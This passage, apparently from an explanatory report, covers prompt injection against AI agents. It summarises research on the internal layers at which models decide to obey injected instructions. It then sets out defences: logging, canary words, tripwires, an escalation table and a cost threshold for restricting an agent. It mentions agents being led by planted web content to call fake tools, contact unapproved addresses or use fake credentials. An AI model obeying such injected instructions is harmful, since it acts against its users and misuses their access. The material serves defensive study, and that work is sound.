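Research on models' internal activity offers a possible explanation. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, studied five open models. In one with 36 processing layers, a simple classifier could distinguish attacks from harmless prompts at every layer with at least 80% accuracy. The researchers then replaced the model's internal state when it was about to obey an attack with an average from runs in which it had resisted. Up to layer 18 this changed little, but at layer 24 it stopped the model from obeying about 90% of the time. The model evidently carries information about the attack long before that information affects whether it complies. However, most of these attacks were direct. For indirect injections, the replacement worked no better than random noise, so the explanation may not apply to attacks planted in web pages.

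### Responding to an odd word

If the travel agent prints a strange word for a real user, the defenders should first check whether it is one of their own markers. Then they should save what the agent read, because the page may change or disappear. Microsoft (2026) warns that attempts to reach sensitive information can go unnoticed without proper logging. David C suggests that the logs may need to include the model's full input and output along with its tool calls. He adds that attackers probably have to refine their attacks, so failed tool calls could reveal an attack at an early stage. This works only if the attackers practise on the target rather than on their own copy.

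The response can then grow with the evidence:

| What the defenders find | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| An odd word or language switch without a known cause | Save the full record and search the agent's sources for an instruction |
| A matching instruction in one source | Block that source, check the agent's saved notes and other sessions that read it, and require approval for messages and payments |
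| A call to a fake tool, or a message to an unapproved address | Hold the call, make the tools read-only and have a person review the session |
| Use of a fake credential | Suspend tool access and replace any real credentials within the agent's reach |

Guidance from the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre includes several of these steps. It recommends blocking the malicious source after an injection, and switching to read-only tools and issuing new credentials after an agent has misused its access.

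Even a tripwire can flag an innocent agent, so Ghifiardi recommends narrow, reversible responses. In the lab, an agent that touched a trap lost access for 15 minutes, and other users were not affected. In a separate test of the same idea, a legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests after the system cut off the attacker.

Hermon and colleagues' rule for deciding when to discard suspicious text can also help decide when to restrict an agent. Acting is worthwhile if:

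probability of an injection > cost of acting needlessly / (cost of acting needlessly + cost of failing to act)

In the earlier example with invented rates, the probability of an injection after a language switch was 2%. A restriction is then worthwhile if an unrestricted injection would do more than 49 times as much harm as a needless restriction. Asking the user to confirm one email takes a few seconds, so it easily meets that condition, but shutting down the session and losing an hour of the user's work may not.
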